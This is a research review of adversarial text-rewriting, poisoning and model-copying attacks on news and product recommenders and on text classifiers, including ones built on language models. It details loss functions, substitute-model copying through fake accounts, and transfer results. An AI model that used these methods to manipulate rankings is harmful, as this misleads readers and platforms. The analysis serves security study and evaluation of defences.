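The simple rule edits popular articles that already resemble the target and chooses the words in a similar way. It achieved 54% to 64% of TDP-CP's improvement without a model to tune on. More than half of the effect may therefore come from putting the target's words into widely read headlines, which should work on almost any recommender that learns from headlines and clicks.

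These results are not comparable with LANCE's rank gains. Randomly ordering the 42,416 articles that LANCE used would give an MRR of about 0.0003. The values of 0.15 to 0.19 here match a random ordering of about 19 to 25 articles, so Zhang and colleagues probably ranked each target within a short list. The averages also cover all 500 target articles, including the 70% used to train the program, so the effect on new articles may be smaller.

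An appendix compares tuning on the substitute with tuning on the attacked recommender. The text gives the largest difference as 0.05, but the largest in the table is 0.005. A difference of 0.05 would be 30% to 48% of TDP-CP's improvement, depending on the recommender. The table is more believable, because none of its twelve entries exceeds 0.005 and the text describes the effect as small.

For TDP-CP, the differences in the table are −0.002 on DeepFM, +0.001 on NAML and +0.003 on NRMS. These are probably noise, because the differences with no attack, where the choice of substitute cannot matter, are at least as large (−0.002, +0.004 and +0.005). Zhang and colleagues attribute the slightly worse result on DeepFM to its weaker handling of individual words, but DeepFM shows the same −0.002 with no attack.

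If the table is right, TDP-CP lost nothing measurable by using a substitute, whereas LANCE lost 83% of its rank gain when it moved from NRMS to NAML. This may be because a poisoning attack changes the data that the attacked recommender learns from. If many readers click on a word in the edited log, any model that fits the log well will learn to favour that word. A rewriting attack has to exploit what a trained model has learned, and two models trained on the same data can still differ considerably.

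The main reason to doubt that TDP-CP is a practical threat is that its attacker sees every reader's click history and can edit articles that other publishers wrote and people have already read. Someone who can edit a platform's stored articles probably works there or has broken in, and would have simpler ways to promote an article. By contrast, Chen and colleagues let their attacker change only the headlines of its own target articles.

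Timing is another obstacle, because the attacker doesn't know when the platform will retrain. Most articles in the Microsoft News log disappeared within two days, so on a platform that retrained weekly, most target articles would expire before the attack took effect.

### ATR: copying a recommender from its scores

ATR is closer to what a publisher could do, because its sellers rewrite only the descriptions of their own products. Oh and colleagues tested it mainly on Amazon books, with about 28,000 readers and 10,000 books, and targeted 1% of the books.

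The main version, ATR-2FT, fine-tunes a small language model in two phases. It first learns the style of the product descriptions. It then continues learning to write them while also reducing a promotion loss:

promotion loss = sum of max(best(u) − score(u, i) + margin, 0)

The sum runs over a sample of readers u and target books i. The term best(u) is the highest score that the recommender gives any book for that reader. Suppose the best book scores 4.8, the target scores 4.3 and the margin is 0.1. The loss is then 0.6, and it reaches zero once the target scores 4.9. Training thus pushes each target towards first place and stops once the target leads by the margin.

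The second phase produces nearly all of the attack's effect. On HybridMF, one of the attacked recommenders, the first phase alone slightly worsened the mean rank, from 542.5 to 550.5, while both phases together improved it to 366.0. The average predicted rating rose only from 4.26 to 4.40, so the scores must be close together, and a small change in wording can move a book past many others.

To reduce the promotion loss, the attacker has to calculate how the score responds to changes in the text, which requires access to the model's internals. An attacker with only query access therefore trains a copy by minimising

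copying error = sum of (attacked recommender's score − copy's score)²

The attacker collects these scores through fake reader accounts, for example 5,000 accounts with up to 50 interactions or queries each. That could mean 250,000 queries to a service with 28,000 real readers. The attacker also has to know whether the recommender treats a reader's history as a sequence. Oh and colleagues describe query access as seeing ranked lists or an item's rank, but their copying error uses numerical scores, which news platforms don't normally show. The error also doesn't include any rewritten descriptions, so the copy isn't trained directly on how the attacked recommender responds to new wording.

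The table gives the target books' mean ranks, where a lower number is better for the attacker. OPT and POINTER are the two language models that Oh and colleagues fine-tuned. OPT generates text freely, while POINTER must keep keywords from the original text.

| Attacked recommender | Original text | OPT, full access | OPT, query access | Retained share, OPT | POINTER, full access | POINTER, query access |
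|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HybridMF | 542.5 | 366.0 | 385.0 | 89% | 464.7 | 380.7 |
| UniSRec | 552.1 | 394.8 | 456.5 | 61% | 443.3 | 523.7 |
| AMR | 549.0 | 497.1 | 529.2 | 38% | 538.3 | 527.3 |
| FDSA | 550.4 | 514.7 | 540.1 | 29% | 541.4 | 550.1 |

The mean ranks are near 550, so the lists probably held about 1,100 books, of which about 100 were targets. By chance, targets would fill about 9% of the first 20 places. On HybridMF, query access raised their share from 11% to 55% (11 of the 20 places). On AMR, the share fell from 9.1% to 8.2%, even though the mean rank improved.

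Using the same architecture for the copy did not ensure that the attack kept a large share of its gain. When Oh and colleagues copied UniSRec with another UniSRec, the attack kept 61%, compared with 89% when they copied HybridMF with a different design, neural collaborative filtering. The copy's accuracy didn't predict success either, as two models can be equally accurate overall and still respond differently to the same rewording. The copy's prediction error was within 4% of the original's for both HybridMF and AMR, yet the attack kept 89% of its gain on HybridMF and 38% on AMR.

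POINTER's gains on HybridMF and AMR were about twice as large with query access as with full access. Oh and colleagues copied these two recommenders with neural collaborative filtering, which they say gives text a high weight. Such a copy may provide a clearer signal about wording than the recommender it imitates. On UniSRec and FDSA, where the copy was a UniSRec model, POINTER lost most of its gain under query access.

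Full access is therefore not an upper limit on what an attacker can achieve. The full-access setup in this experiment also didn't match the test exactly, because OPT's training used its own text vectors and the test used vectors from a different text encoder.

The retained share also depends on the dataset. For OPT on HybridMF, it was 89% on books, 58% on films and 44% on electronics. Copying the recommender added little on electronics, where the query-access attack gained 145 places and A2T, a word-substitution attack, gained 116. Oh and colleagues had tuned A2T without any feedback from the recommender, using a classifier that separates high ratings from low ones.

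ATR-ICL, the other version of ATR, shows a larger language model (Llama 2) a few of ATR-2FT's rewrites and asks it to imitate them. By mean rank, it beat the OPT version of ATR-2FT on three of the four recommenders, although Oh and colleagues conclude that ATR-2FT with query access works better. On UniSRec, ATR-ICL gained 119 places and the OPT version gained 96. The exception was HybridMF, where ATR-ICL gained 6 places and the OPT version gained 158.

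Oh and colleagues classify ATR-ICL as an attack without full access because it doesn't fine-tune the larger model. However, they don't specify whether ATR-ICL's examples came from the full-access or the query-access version of ATR-2FT. If the examples came from the full-access version, the results provide little evidence about an attacker outside the platform.

The rewrites often contain promotional phrases such as "best romance books", and some contain invented facts. Oh and colleagues argue that invented facts matter less in an attack because its purpose is promotion. A news publisher that invented facts, however, would risk its reputation. Five people compared 100 sets of descriptions for realism. They chose ATR-2FT's version 32 times and GPT-2's 9 times, so they presumably chose the original the other 59 times.

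Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest because TDP-CP swaps single words and ATR-2FT uses language models with at most about 350 million parameters, far weaker than the models publishers can use today. ATR-2FT also did poorly on news. In the LANCE comparison, it gained only about 400 places on NAML, even with the recommender's own text encoder.

### Item IDs as protection

FDSA resisted ATR best. The strongest full-access attack gained only 36 places on it, compared with 177 on HybridMF. Oh and colleagues suggest this is because FDSA relies heavily on item IDs. It learns a vector for each item from past interactions, and rewriting the item's description doesn't change that vector. They attribute AMR's resistance to its training on deliberately disturbed features. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't test either by changing one part of a recommender and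 repeating the attack.

*ID-Free Not Risk-Free* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) provides some indirect support. Wang and colleagues tested ATR-2FT and five other text attacks on four recommenders that use no item IDs, and ranked the recommenders by how much they rely on text. On beauty products, ATR-2FT got target items into users' first 50 recommendations nearly seven times as often on the most text-reliant recommender as on the least. The ratio was about four on musical instruments and two on office products. However, the ranking is Wang and colleagues' own judgement, and a comparison among recommenders without IDs can't show how much protection IDs give.

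News recommenders such as NAML, NRMS and LSTUR do not use article IDs, so they lack this protection. The FDSA results are therefore probably the least relevant to news of all the results on books.

### How substitute tests differ from direct tests

An experiment like ATR shows whether an attacker can build a good enough substitute, and how much copying errors weaken the attack. The direct tests of LANCE leave out the copying step, because their attacker uses a working recommender's rankings.

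But LANCE's attacker learns nothing from the rankings of the attacked recommender, while ATR's substitute is a copy of it. ATR could succeed even if independently built recommenders had no weaknesses in common, because each attack uses a new copy. ATR's results therefore show that an attacker can learn enough from a recommender's scores to attack it, and only LANCE's results are direct evidence about shared weaknesses. A platform could obstruct ATR by hiding scores and blocking fake accounts, but this wouldn't stop a publisher who had tuned an attack on another model.

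TDP-CP falls between the two. Its substitute model gets no feedback from the attacked recommender, so the experiment directly tests transfer across architectures. But all the models learn from the same click log, which the attacker can read and alter.

### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

The closest recent successor to ATR is PUDA, an attack on recommenders that prompt a language model with a reader's history to get the next item. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes the attacker knows neither the model nor the platform's instructions to it. The attacker sees 20% of the interactions, guesses the instructions and trains a small substitute model partly on the platform's answers. PUDA then rewrites product titles to resemble those of frequently recommended items and adds fake accounts equal in number to 2% of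 the real users.

On beauty products, the share of users with a target item in their first ten recommendations rose from 0.0105% to 0.0405%, or from about 4 to 16 of 40,226 users. The attack used roughly 800 fake accounts. On books, PUDA placed a target item in the first 50 recommendations for 0.0657% of users, the same share as an attack that only added stray punctuation to titles and used no fake accounts. The targets were hard to promote because they were among the least popular items in each catalogue, but the practical effect was very small.

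The conditions also favoured the substitute because it was a one-billion-parameter Llama model imitating a three-billion-parameter Llama model in the same recommender design. Zhao, Wang and colleagues compared three ways of guessing the hidden instructions and found that the one whose substitute agreed most with the attacked recommender also produced the strongest attack. Agreement was much lower for the first five recommendations than for the first 50 or 100, so the substitute was least reliable at the top of the list, where reliability matters most to an attacker.

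Results were erratic when the substitute was less similar to the target model. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Get the Agents Drunk*, tuned several ordinary text attacks on a Llama 3 substitute and tested them on shopping recommenders built on GPT-3.5. One word-substitution attack raised the share of users who saw the target item in first place from 4% to 16% in one test, but lowered it from 4% to 2% in another. Each test apparently had only about 100 users.

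Tuning an attack on several substitute models at once, as TDP-CP did with LSTUR and NPA, may help it transfer. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tuned word substitutions on four text classifiers and made a fifth, BERT, misclassify 58.8% of news texts, compared with 12.7% for an older method that also combined several models. An attack counted as successful if any of up to ten altered versions of a text worked, so the attacker still needed some access to the attacked model.

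Other recent attacks do not alter text. *AlignPoison* (2026) keeps item descriptions fixed and inserts false interaction histories, and *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) likewise uses a substitute model to design sequences of false clicks. A publisher who can only edit headlines cannot use either method.

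## Experiments on product recommenders and text classifiers where transfer fails

The main evidence against transfer comes from *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), by a different team from the one behind TDP-CP. It used word-substitution attacks on Amazon product titles to promote the products. A title tuned on one recommender did better than the original title on another only if both recommenders had the same text encoder. Otherwise it did worse than the original. LANCE's attacks improved the mean rank on every news recommender tested, but those recommenders all used BERT-base. The results are therefore compatible, and neither shows whether an attack on news would still work with a different text encoder.

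### Tuning one title at a time

The attacker looks for an altered title t′ that maximises

average of f(u, t′) over a sample of users u

where f is the recommender's score for that user and title. There are far too many possible titles to try them all, so the attacker searches word by word. In TextFooler, the method used for the main transfer tests, the search first deletes each word in turn to find out which ones affect the score most. It then takes the most influential word and tries replacements with similar word vectors and the same part of speech, rejecting any that change the sentence too much by an automatic measure of similarity. It keeps the best replacement, moves on to the next word and stops once the score has risen enough.

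Every title needs its own search, and nothing learned from one title helps with the next. On sports products, TextFooler needed about 88 queries per title and changed 3.4 words on average.

The attack had a large direct effect on RecFormer, a recommender built on the Longformer language model. For sports products, average exposure (the share of users with a given target product in their first 50 recommendations) rose from 0.0028 to 0.0155, or from about one user in 355 to one in 65. The targets were a random tenth of the catalogue, so their initial exposure was close to the average for all products (50/18,357, or 0.0027). The same attack raised exposure from 0.0046 to 0.0284 for beauty products and from 0.0044 to 0.0223 for toys. Adding words such as "great" and "perfect" to the end of a title had no effect on toys and lowered exposure by about 15% for sports and beauty products.

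Two examples suggest that the search often exploits something other than meaning. For a toy called "Little People Surprise Sounds Fun Park", replacing "People" with either "Inhabitants" or the misspelling "ePople" raised exposure from 1.1% to 7.0%. The misspelling adds no appealing meaning, so the gain probably came from removing "People" from the model's input. In the other example, changing "Smart Tablet" to "Canny Table" raised exposure from 0.8% to 7.7%, but the new words no longer describe the product.

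### The transfer results

Zhang and colleagues took titles tuned on one of three recommenders and submitted them unchanged to the other two. TALLRec and CoLLM, both built on the large language model LLaMA, can't rank a whole catalogue, so the table gives their average predicted probability that a user would want the product. For RecFormer, it gives exposure. Each cell shows the value for the original titles, then for the altered ones.

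| Source recommender | Attacked recommender | Same text encoder? | Sports | Beauty | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLLM | TALLRec | yes | 0.104, 0.122 | 0.159, 0.211 | 0.680, 0.729 |
| TALLRec | CoLLM | yes | 0.587, 0.625 | 0.216, 0.273 | 0.360, 0.397 |
| RecFormer | TALLRec | no | 0.104, 0.086 | 0.159, 0.149 | 0.680, 0.659 |
| RecFormer | CoLLM | no | 0.587, 0.580 | 0.216, 0.206 | 0.360, 0.333 |
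| TALLRec | RecFormer | no | 0.00198, 0.00086 | 0.00144, 0.00040 | 0.00408, 0.00255 |
| CoLLM | RecFormer | no | 0.00198, 0.00103 | 0.00144, 0.00064 | 0.00408, 0.00187 |

All six results with a shared text encoder are gains, and all twelve with different encoders are losses. The results have no error bars, and the twelve aren't independent because they reuse the same titles and recommenders, but a pattern this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance.

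Transfer between the LLaMA recommenders was partial. Titles tuned on CoLLM raised its average score by 0.078 for sports products, 0.161 for beauty products and 0.192 for toys. Titles tuned on TALLRec raised it by 0.038, 0.057 and 0.037, so they kept about 48%, 35% and 19% of the direct gains, measured in scores rather than ranks. The direct gains come from a comparison with fake-account attacks, because the paper's main results for CoLLM repeat those for another recommender, P5, line by line, evidently by mistake.

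The same calculation isn't possible for TALLRec. Its average score for the original sports titles is 0.104 in the transfer test but 0.040 in the main experiment, and the other two categories have similar mismatches. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have used a different selection of products.

They conclude that attacks transfer only between recommenders with the same language model. This goes a little beyond the evidence, because TALLRec and CoLLM share much more than LLaMA. Both receive a written prompt that lists products the user liked and asks whether the user would enjoy another one, and both answer yes or no. CoLLM mainly adds information from user and product IDs. RecFormer instead turns the user's history and each product into vectors and compares them. Any of these differences could have stopped the transfer. A better test would change only the language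 model inside TALLRec.

*A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) overstates how well attacks transfer. It describes malicious texts as transferring across recommenders based on large language models, but doesn't mention that attacks lose effectiveness when transferred between different encoders.

### Why the altered titles did worse than the originals

Titles tuned on TALLRec lost 57% of their exposure on RecFormer for sports products and 72% for beauty products. If the word changes had merely been irrelevant to RecFormer, exposure should have stayed about the same. It probably fell because replacing words damages a title. The search finds replacements whose benefit on the source recommender outweighs the damage, but only the damage remains on a recommender where the replacements have no such benefit.

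The experiment has no control with the same number of random synonym replacements, so this can't be checked. If random replacements were to cut exposure on RecFormer by 80%, for example, some of the tuned titles' benefit would have transferred, though not enough to help the attacker.

Fluent rewriting seems to do less damage. Zhang and colleagues also had ChatGPT write more attractive titles without feedback. The text-quality scores are identical throughout, so they apparently submitted the same titles to every recommender. On beauty products, these titles raised exposure by 27% on the original RecFormer but lowered it by 18% on a version fine-tuned on Amazon data. They raised the average score by 3% on TALLRec and lowered it by 4% on P5. Across the four models and three product categories, nine of the twelve results were gains, mostly small.

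Even a single model can respond differently to the same title on different tasks. P5 uses one language model for several recommendation tasks. Titles tuned on its direct recommendation task raised the average score on another task, predicting a user's next item, by 0.022 to 0.040, compared with 0.076 to 0.264 on the direct task. Zhang and colleagues call this strong transfer, but if the two tasks use comparable scales, which they may not, the attack kept only 15% to 28% of its effect.

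### Imitating popular items

TextSimu should depend less on any one model. Wang and colleagues designed it on the assumption that recommenders favour the wording of popular items. The attacker finds the popular items most similar to the target and extracts their recurring keywords. Several language-model agents, each with a different persona, then rewrite the target's description to resemble the popular ones. The attacker submits a combined version of their rewrites to the recommender, checks whether it recommends the item more often, and has the agents revise the text.

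On beauty products, TextSimu had the highest hit rate of the six attacks on all four recommenders. Hit rate is how often the target items appear in the first 50 recommendations. TextSimu's hit rate ranged from 2.8% on MoRec, the recommender that relies least on text, to 7.4% on RecFormer. The next best attack, ATR-2FT, ranged from 0.9% to 5.9%. On a much larger set of office products, TextSimu's hit rate was only 0.9% to 1.25%.

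Wang and colleagues' attack succeeded on four recommenders, but each attack used feedback from the recommender it was tested on, so these results aren't evidence of transfer. They also put the altered descriptions into the training data, so the test combines rewriting with poisoning. When they varied the language model used to write the text, the hit rate for beauty products on RecFormer was 6.4% with Gemma, 6.7% with ChatGLM2, 7.4% with GPT-4o mini and 8.6% with Llama 3. The method therefore doesn't need one particular language model, but it is unknown whether text produced for one recommender would work on another.

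The comparison also happens to test word substitution without useful feedback. Wang and colleagues found that TextFooler had a hit rate of only 0.12% against RecFormer on beauty products. This seems to contradict the 2.84% exposure that Zhang and colleagues report, but Wang and colleagues list that method separately, as TextRecAttack, and found a hit rate of 2.94% for it. The difference is probably that TextRecAttack keeps the changes that improve recommendations, while plain TextFooler, as Wang and colleagues describe it, just replaces important words with synonyms. The two experiments used different selections of products, so the close match between 2.84% and 2.94% is partly luck. Still, the gap between 0.12% and 2.94% suggests that a word-substitution attack needs feedback from a recommender.

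Zhao and colleagues' test of imitating popular news is weak evidence against TextSimu, because their language models were given popular articles but no keywords, agents or feedback. Their objection that popular topics change too quickly applies mainly to old examples. A publisher can imitate this morning's most-read articles, and a recommender trained on last week's clicks may still rank last week's topics highly. The more serious limit may be that a publisher can't give an article about a council budget the topic of a celebrity wedding without changing its meaning.

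### Which differences between text classifiers matter

Researchers studied transfer between text classifiers before anyone tested it on recommenders. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, trained 63 models to sort news by topic or film reviews by sentiment. They attacked one model with word substitutions and counted how often the altered texts also fooled another.

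Some models are easier to fool than others, so a raw success rate would be misleading. For each model, they trained a twin with the same design but different random starting values, and measured how often attacks on one twin fooled the other. They then changed one feature of the source model at a time and recorded how far the success rate fell below this baseline. The table gives the average fall in percentage points. PWWS replaces the most influential words first, and the genetic search combines and mutates many candidate texts.

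| Difference between the models | News, PWWS | News, genetic search | Reviews, PWWS | Reviews, genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation (how text is split into pieces) | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Network type | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Word vectors | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

The order is the same in every column, but the sizes vary. Changing the tokenisation reduces the attacker's success by nearly 30 points with PWWS but by at most five with the genetic search, so how much these differences protect a model depends heavily on the attack.

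In a news recommender, all four features belong to the text encoder. LANCE's three recommenders had the same kind of encoder, so they didn't differ in any of the ways listed in the table. By this standard, conditions for transfer were nearly ideal, but the attack lost about two thirds or more of its rank gain on NAML and NRMS. The parts outside the encoder, or the separate fine-tuning of each copy, must matter too.

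Texts that fooled LSTM models, an older kind of network, also fooled models of the BERT family 19% of the time, compared with 36% in the other direction. Yuan and colleagues suggest that BERT models spread their attention over more words, so changing a few has less effect.

Their most relevant result for news comes from word-replacement rules that can be applied to any text. To create the rules, they combined six models and recorded which replacements changed the combined prediction most across the whole training set. The rules don't always preserve meaning. For example, replacing "President" with "Chairman" can produce "Chairman Bush". On news topic classification, the rules fooled the 63 models 69.0% of the time without querying the model under attack. PWWS, which was tuned on each text with about 176 queries, succeeded 69.1% of the time. In a separate test on judging whether one sentence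 follows from another, similar rules fooled XLNet 68% of the time, even though XLNet wasn't used to create them. Word substitution can therefore transfer well if the attacker looks for changes that work across many texts and models.

Rules based only on how often each word occurs with each label in the training data, without any model, fooled the classifiers 39.6% of the time on news and 79.0% on reviews, so much of what transfers may come from the data.

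### What later work confirmed and revised

Liu and colleagues retested these rules in 2026 with a tighter limit on how much of a text could change. On news topics, the success rate fell from 33.0% in the original study to 22.4% against BERT, from 75.9% to 23.5% against an LSTM, and from 75.1% to 22.2% against a convolutional network. Against Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-3.5, the rules worked 12% to 22% of the time. The original study allowed up to 30% of the words to change, and its higher success rates depended a good deal on that limit.

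The paper's own SEP-Attack, tuned on small classifiers, did much better. It fooled the three large language models in 32% to 42% of cases on news topics and 64% to 73% on reviews. It also fooled BERT almost as often as the older networks, so BERT's apparent resistance seems to have been mainly to weaker attacks. Word substitutions fitted to individual texts therefore clearly transferred to models with different text encoders.

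Researchers have examined the ranking of the four features less closely. Liu and colleagues name differences in tokenisation as an obstacle but don't measure their effect. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) supports the importance of network type. Its attacker uses one model to choose which training texts to poison, then attacks another. Texts chosen with BERT, RoBERTa or DistilBERT worked well against all three, while texts chosen with an LSTM generally worked less well against them.

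Attacking a classifier is easier than attacking a recommender. An attack on a classifier succeeds if it causes any mistake, so general damage to the text helps. A promotion attack on a recommender has to raise the text's score. A replacement word that disrupts every model may make a classifier choose the wrong label, but it will probably make a recommender rank the item lower. High transfer rates between classifiers therefore don't imply that promotion attacks will transfer equally well.

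### Reconciling the positive and negative results

The kind of attack or the text encoder could explain why LANCE succeeded on news while the attacks on products failed to transfer. TextFooler tailors a few word changes to one title and one model, while LANCE trains a language model on thousands of examples and may learn wording patterns that work more widely. LANCE's recommenders also shared a text encoder, whereas RecFormer didn't share one with TALLRec or CoLLM. The table arranges the recommender experiments by attack type and by whether the models shared an encoder.

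| Attack | Same text encoder | Different text encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Words fitted to one title | TALLRec and CoLLM: gains in all six tests | RecFormer and either of the others: losses in all twelve tests |
| Trained rewriting model | LANCE on news: average gains in all six tests, three of them distinguishable from chance | None on news; ATR on books gained, but with feedback from the attacked recommender |

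The same attack transferred in one cell of the first row and failed in the other, which rules out the simplest version of the first explanation, that fitting words to one title by itself prevents transfer. Something about the pair of recommenders also matters, whether it is the text encoder or another feature that TALLRec and CoLLM share.

The first column shows little evidence that a trained rewriting model transfers better. LANCE kept 17% to 97% of its rank gain, and TextFooler kept roughly 19% to 48% of its score gain on CoLLM. Rank gain and score gain differ too much for a close comparison, but if general rewriting patterns gave LANCE a large advantage, its lowest shares should be higher.

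The lower right cell is the one that matters for real platforms, but its evidence is indirect. With only query access, ATR's OPT version improved the mean rank on all four book recommenders, even though the text encoder changed between training and test. Oh and colleagues also tried three word-substitution attacks tuned on a separate rating classifier. These produced seven gains and five losses on books, and only two gains exceeded six places. The comparison favors trained rewriting, but it is unfair because the rewriting model learned from a copy of the attacked recommender, while the word-substitution attacks had no information about it. Those attacks also changed only a few words in descriptions of up to 100 words.

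The data therefore can't show whether LANCE transferred because it learned generally useful wording, because BERT-base responds similarly to certain phrases wherever it is used, or both. The general rules for classifiers and the ATR results make some transfer across encoders plausible. The product results are a reason to expect less transfer than LANCE achieved, and weak attacks could even result in a loss.

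### News recommenders built on large language models

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a text attack on a news recommender built on a modern large language model. The closest is a supplementary test by Zhang and colleagues, who fine-tuned RecFormer on MIND-small and used TextFooler to raise exposure from 0.0072 to 0.0456. They count RecFormer as based on a large language model, but it is built on Longformer, a 2020 model closer to BERT than to today's chatbots. They attacked only this one news recommender, so the test does not measure transfer. The most recent study of attacks on news recommenders, by Chen and colleagues in November 2026, still uses NAML, NRMS and LSTUR.

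How an attack would work depends on what the language model does. A news recommender could give the model a candidate headline and have it predict whether the reader would like it, as TALLRec does for products. The direct attacks on TALLRec and CoLLM suggest that this design would be vulnerable to an attacker with query access.

Other recommenders generate a headline they predict the reader will want, which the platform then has to match to a real article. In *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity*, Ishihara (2026) trained a Llama 3 model of this kind on about 20 million reading sessions from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, but didn't test any attacks on it. The model tended to repeat popular headlines it had memorised. From 193,815 different starting headlines, it produced only 20,689 distinct ones, and a single partly garbled headline made up 13% of the output. Only 2,461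 of its outputs exactly matched the headline that readers most often opened next.

A new article can't benefit from memorisation in the same way, because its headline wasn't in the training data. If the platform picks the real article closest to the generated headline, a publisher might gain by imitating headlines that the model often repeats, such as those of a popular series. Ishihara recommends restricting the model to generating headlines in the current catalogue. A publisher could then try opening a headline with words to which the model assigns high probability. Both attacks would exploit what one model had memorised from one newspaper's readers, so they would probably transfer poorly to a platform whose model was trained on different articles.

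## Why the same rewrite can work on several recommenders

A rewrite raises an article in two recommenders if, in each one, the new wording shifts the article's vector in a direction that suits readers on average. Recommenders with the same text encoder should produce similar shifts, and recommenders trained on the same clicks should learn similar preferences for the average reader. There is evidence for both causes, but no experiment on news separates them. Plain machine rewriting mostly lowered news articles in the ranking, so source bias can't explain LANCE's success. Source bias is the tendency of ranking models to place machine-written text above human text with the same content, and it is common in search and product recommendation.

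### The average reader

Suppose a rewrite moves the article vector by d. The score for a reader with vector u then changes by u · d. Averaging over N readers gives

mean score gain = (u₁ · d + … + u_N · d) / N = ū · d

where ū is the mean of the reader vectors. The mean gain therefore depends only on the shift and the average reader.

If readers' tastes pointed in every direction and cancelled out, ū would be close to zero and no rewrite could raise the mean score much. An attack on all readers at once therefore depends on a taste they share, such as a liking for a certain kind of headline.

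Suppose a source recommender has three readers, whose vectors are (1, 2), (1, −1) and (1, −1). Their average is (1, 0). A rewrite that shifts the article's vector by (0.5, 0.1) raises the article's score by 0.7 for the first reader and 0.4 for each of the other two. The mean gain is 0.5, which equals the dot product of the average reader vector and the shift, (1, 0) · (0.5, 0.1).

Now the publisher submits the same headline to recommenders B and C, which have text encoders and reader vectors of their own.

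| Recommender | Average reader | Shift from the same rewrite | Mean score gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.50 |
| B | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.32 |
| C | (0.8, 0.4) | (−0.3, 0.1) | −0.24 + 0.04 = −0.20 |

The attack transfers to B but backfires on C. B and C have the same average reader, so the failure comes from C's encoder, which might split an unusual word into different pieces. A different average reader could also stop the transfer. If B kept its encoder but had an average reader of (0.2, −0.5), the gain would be 0.06 − 0.10 = −0.04.

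Transfer depends only on whether ū · d is positive for each recommender, computed from that recommender's own vectors. The shifts of two recommenders can't be meaningfully compared directly, because the axes of each vector space are arbitrary. Rotating all of a recommender's reader and article vectors together changes the vectors but leaves every score the same.

A rewrite can raise an article's mean score but worsen its mean rank. Suppose another rewrite shifts the article by (0.2, 0.3) in the source recommender. The first reader's score rises by 0.8 and the other two fall by 0.1, so the mean gain is 0.2. The article's change in rank for each reader depends on how many competitors have scores between its old and new scores. The rise of 0.8 might move it past only 100 articles near the top of the first reader's list, where scores are far apart. Each fall of 0.1 might put it behind another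 2,000 articles in the crowded middle of the other lists. The mean rank would then worsen by 1,300 places.

### Earlier theories of transfer

The general theory comes from work on classifiers, mostly of images. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2019), Demontis, Melis and colleagues analysed attacks in which the attacker uses one model to choose a small change to an input, then submits the changed input to another model. To a first approximation, the damage depends on how sensitive the second model is to such changes and on how well the two models' gradients align. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the input raises a model's error fastest.

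In a dot-product recommender, the gradient of the mean score with respect to the article vector is the mean user vector, ū. But unlike two image classifiers, which receive the same pixels, two recommenders have only the words in common, and a publisher can't change a word by a small amount. The nearest equivalent to gradient alignment is the extent to which the same changes of wording raise the mean score in both recommenders.

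Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues offered a reason for such agreement in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Training data contain patterns that predict the right answer but are so fragile that a tiny change to the input can reverse them. To test this, they altered images slightly so that a classifier mistook them for another class, labelled them as that class, and trained a new model on them. The new model classified unaltered images far better than chance, so the alterations must have contained patterns that are useful on real images. Models trained on similar data tend to learn the same fragile patterns, so an attack that exploits them transfers. In news, such a pattern would be a phrasing that correlated with clicks in the Microsoft log but didn't make an article more worth reading.

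More recent work suggests that different text encoders arrange texts in similar patterns. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues translated vectors from one text encoder into the space of another without using any texts that both had encoded, which can only work if the patterns are similar. This similarity is of limited help to an attacker, because two encoders can both group football articles together and still differ in where they place two wordings of the same football headline.

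### Reliance on wording

News recommenders respond to wording because they rely on text instead of item IDs, but this doesn't explain why two of them would respond to the same wording in the same way.

The amount of text a recommender uses may matter too. In the LANCE experiments, ATR-2FT raised articles in the rankings on NAML, which uses abstracts, but lowered them by 212 places on NRMS and 202 on LSTUR, neither of which uses abstracts. Zhao and colleagues think the shorter input is the likely reason. Shorter input doesn't always prevent a rewrite from working, though, since LANCE itself worked on NRMS.

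### Source bias across text encoders

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Retrievers Are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, named source bias after finding that neural search models tend to rank machine-written passages above human ones with the same meaning. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, repeated the main test with three of the search models and got the same result. They mixed human passages with versions rewritten by Llama 2 and measured how highly each model ranked the right passage in each version. Their measure of preference is

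relative difference = 100 × (human − machine) / average of the two

where "human" and "machine" are the accuracy scores for each version. It runs from −200 to 200, and negative values favour machine text. For first place in the ranking, the three models scored between −7 and −47 on two collections. (The printed formula omits the halving in the average, but the reported values include it.) Older search methods that match words instead of vectors behave less uniformly, with preferences that vary, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

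The evidence closest to news recommendation comes from Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Escalation of Source Bias in User, Data, and Recommender System*. They used ChatGPT, Llama 2, Mistral and Gemini to rewrite Amazon product descriptions, with no further instructions. Four recommenders, trained only on the human-written descriptions, then ranked both versions in the same list to predict which product a user would review next. Each recommender ran once with BERT as its text encoder and once with RoBERTa.

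The recommenders favoured the machine version in 85 of 88 combinations of recommender, encoder, product category and rewriting model. All three exceptions involved ChatGPT. The table gives the relative difference for ChatGPT's rewrites, based on the top five places and averaged over the four recommenders.

| Text encoder | Health | Beauty | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −16 | −29 | −31 |
| RoBERTa | −31 | −7 | −20 |

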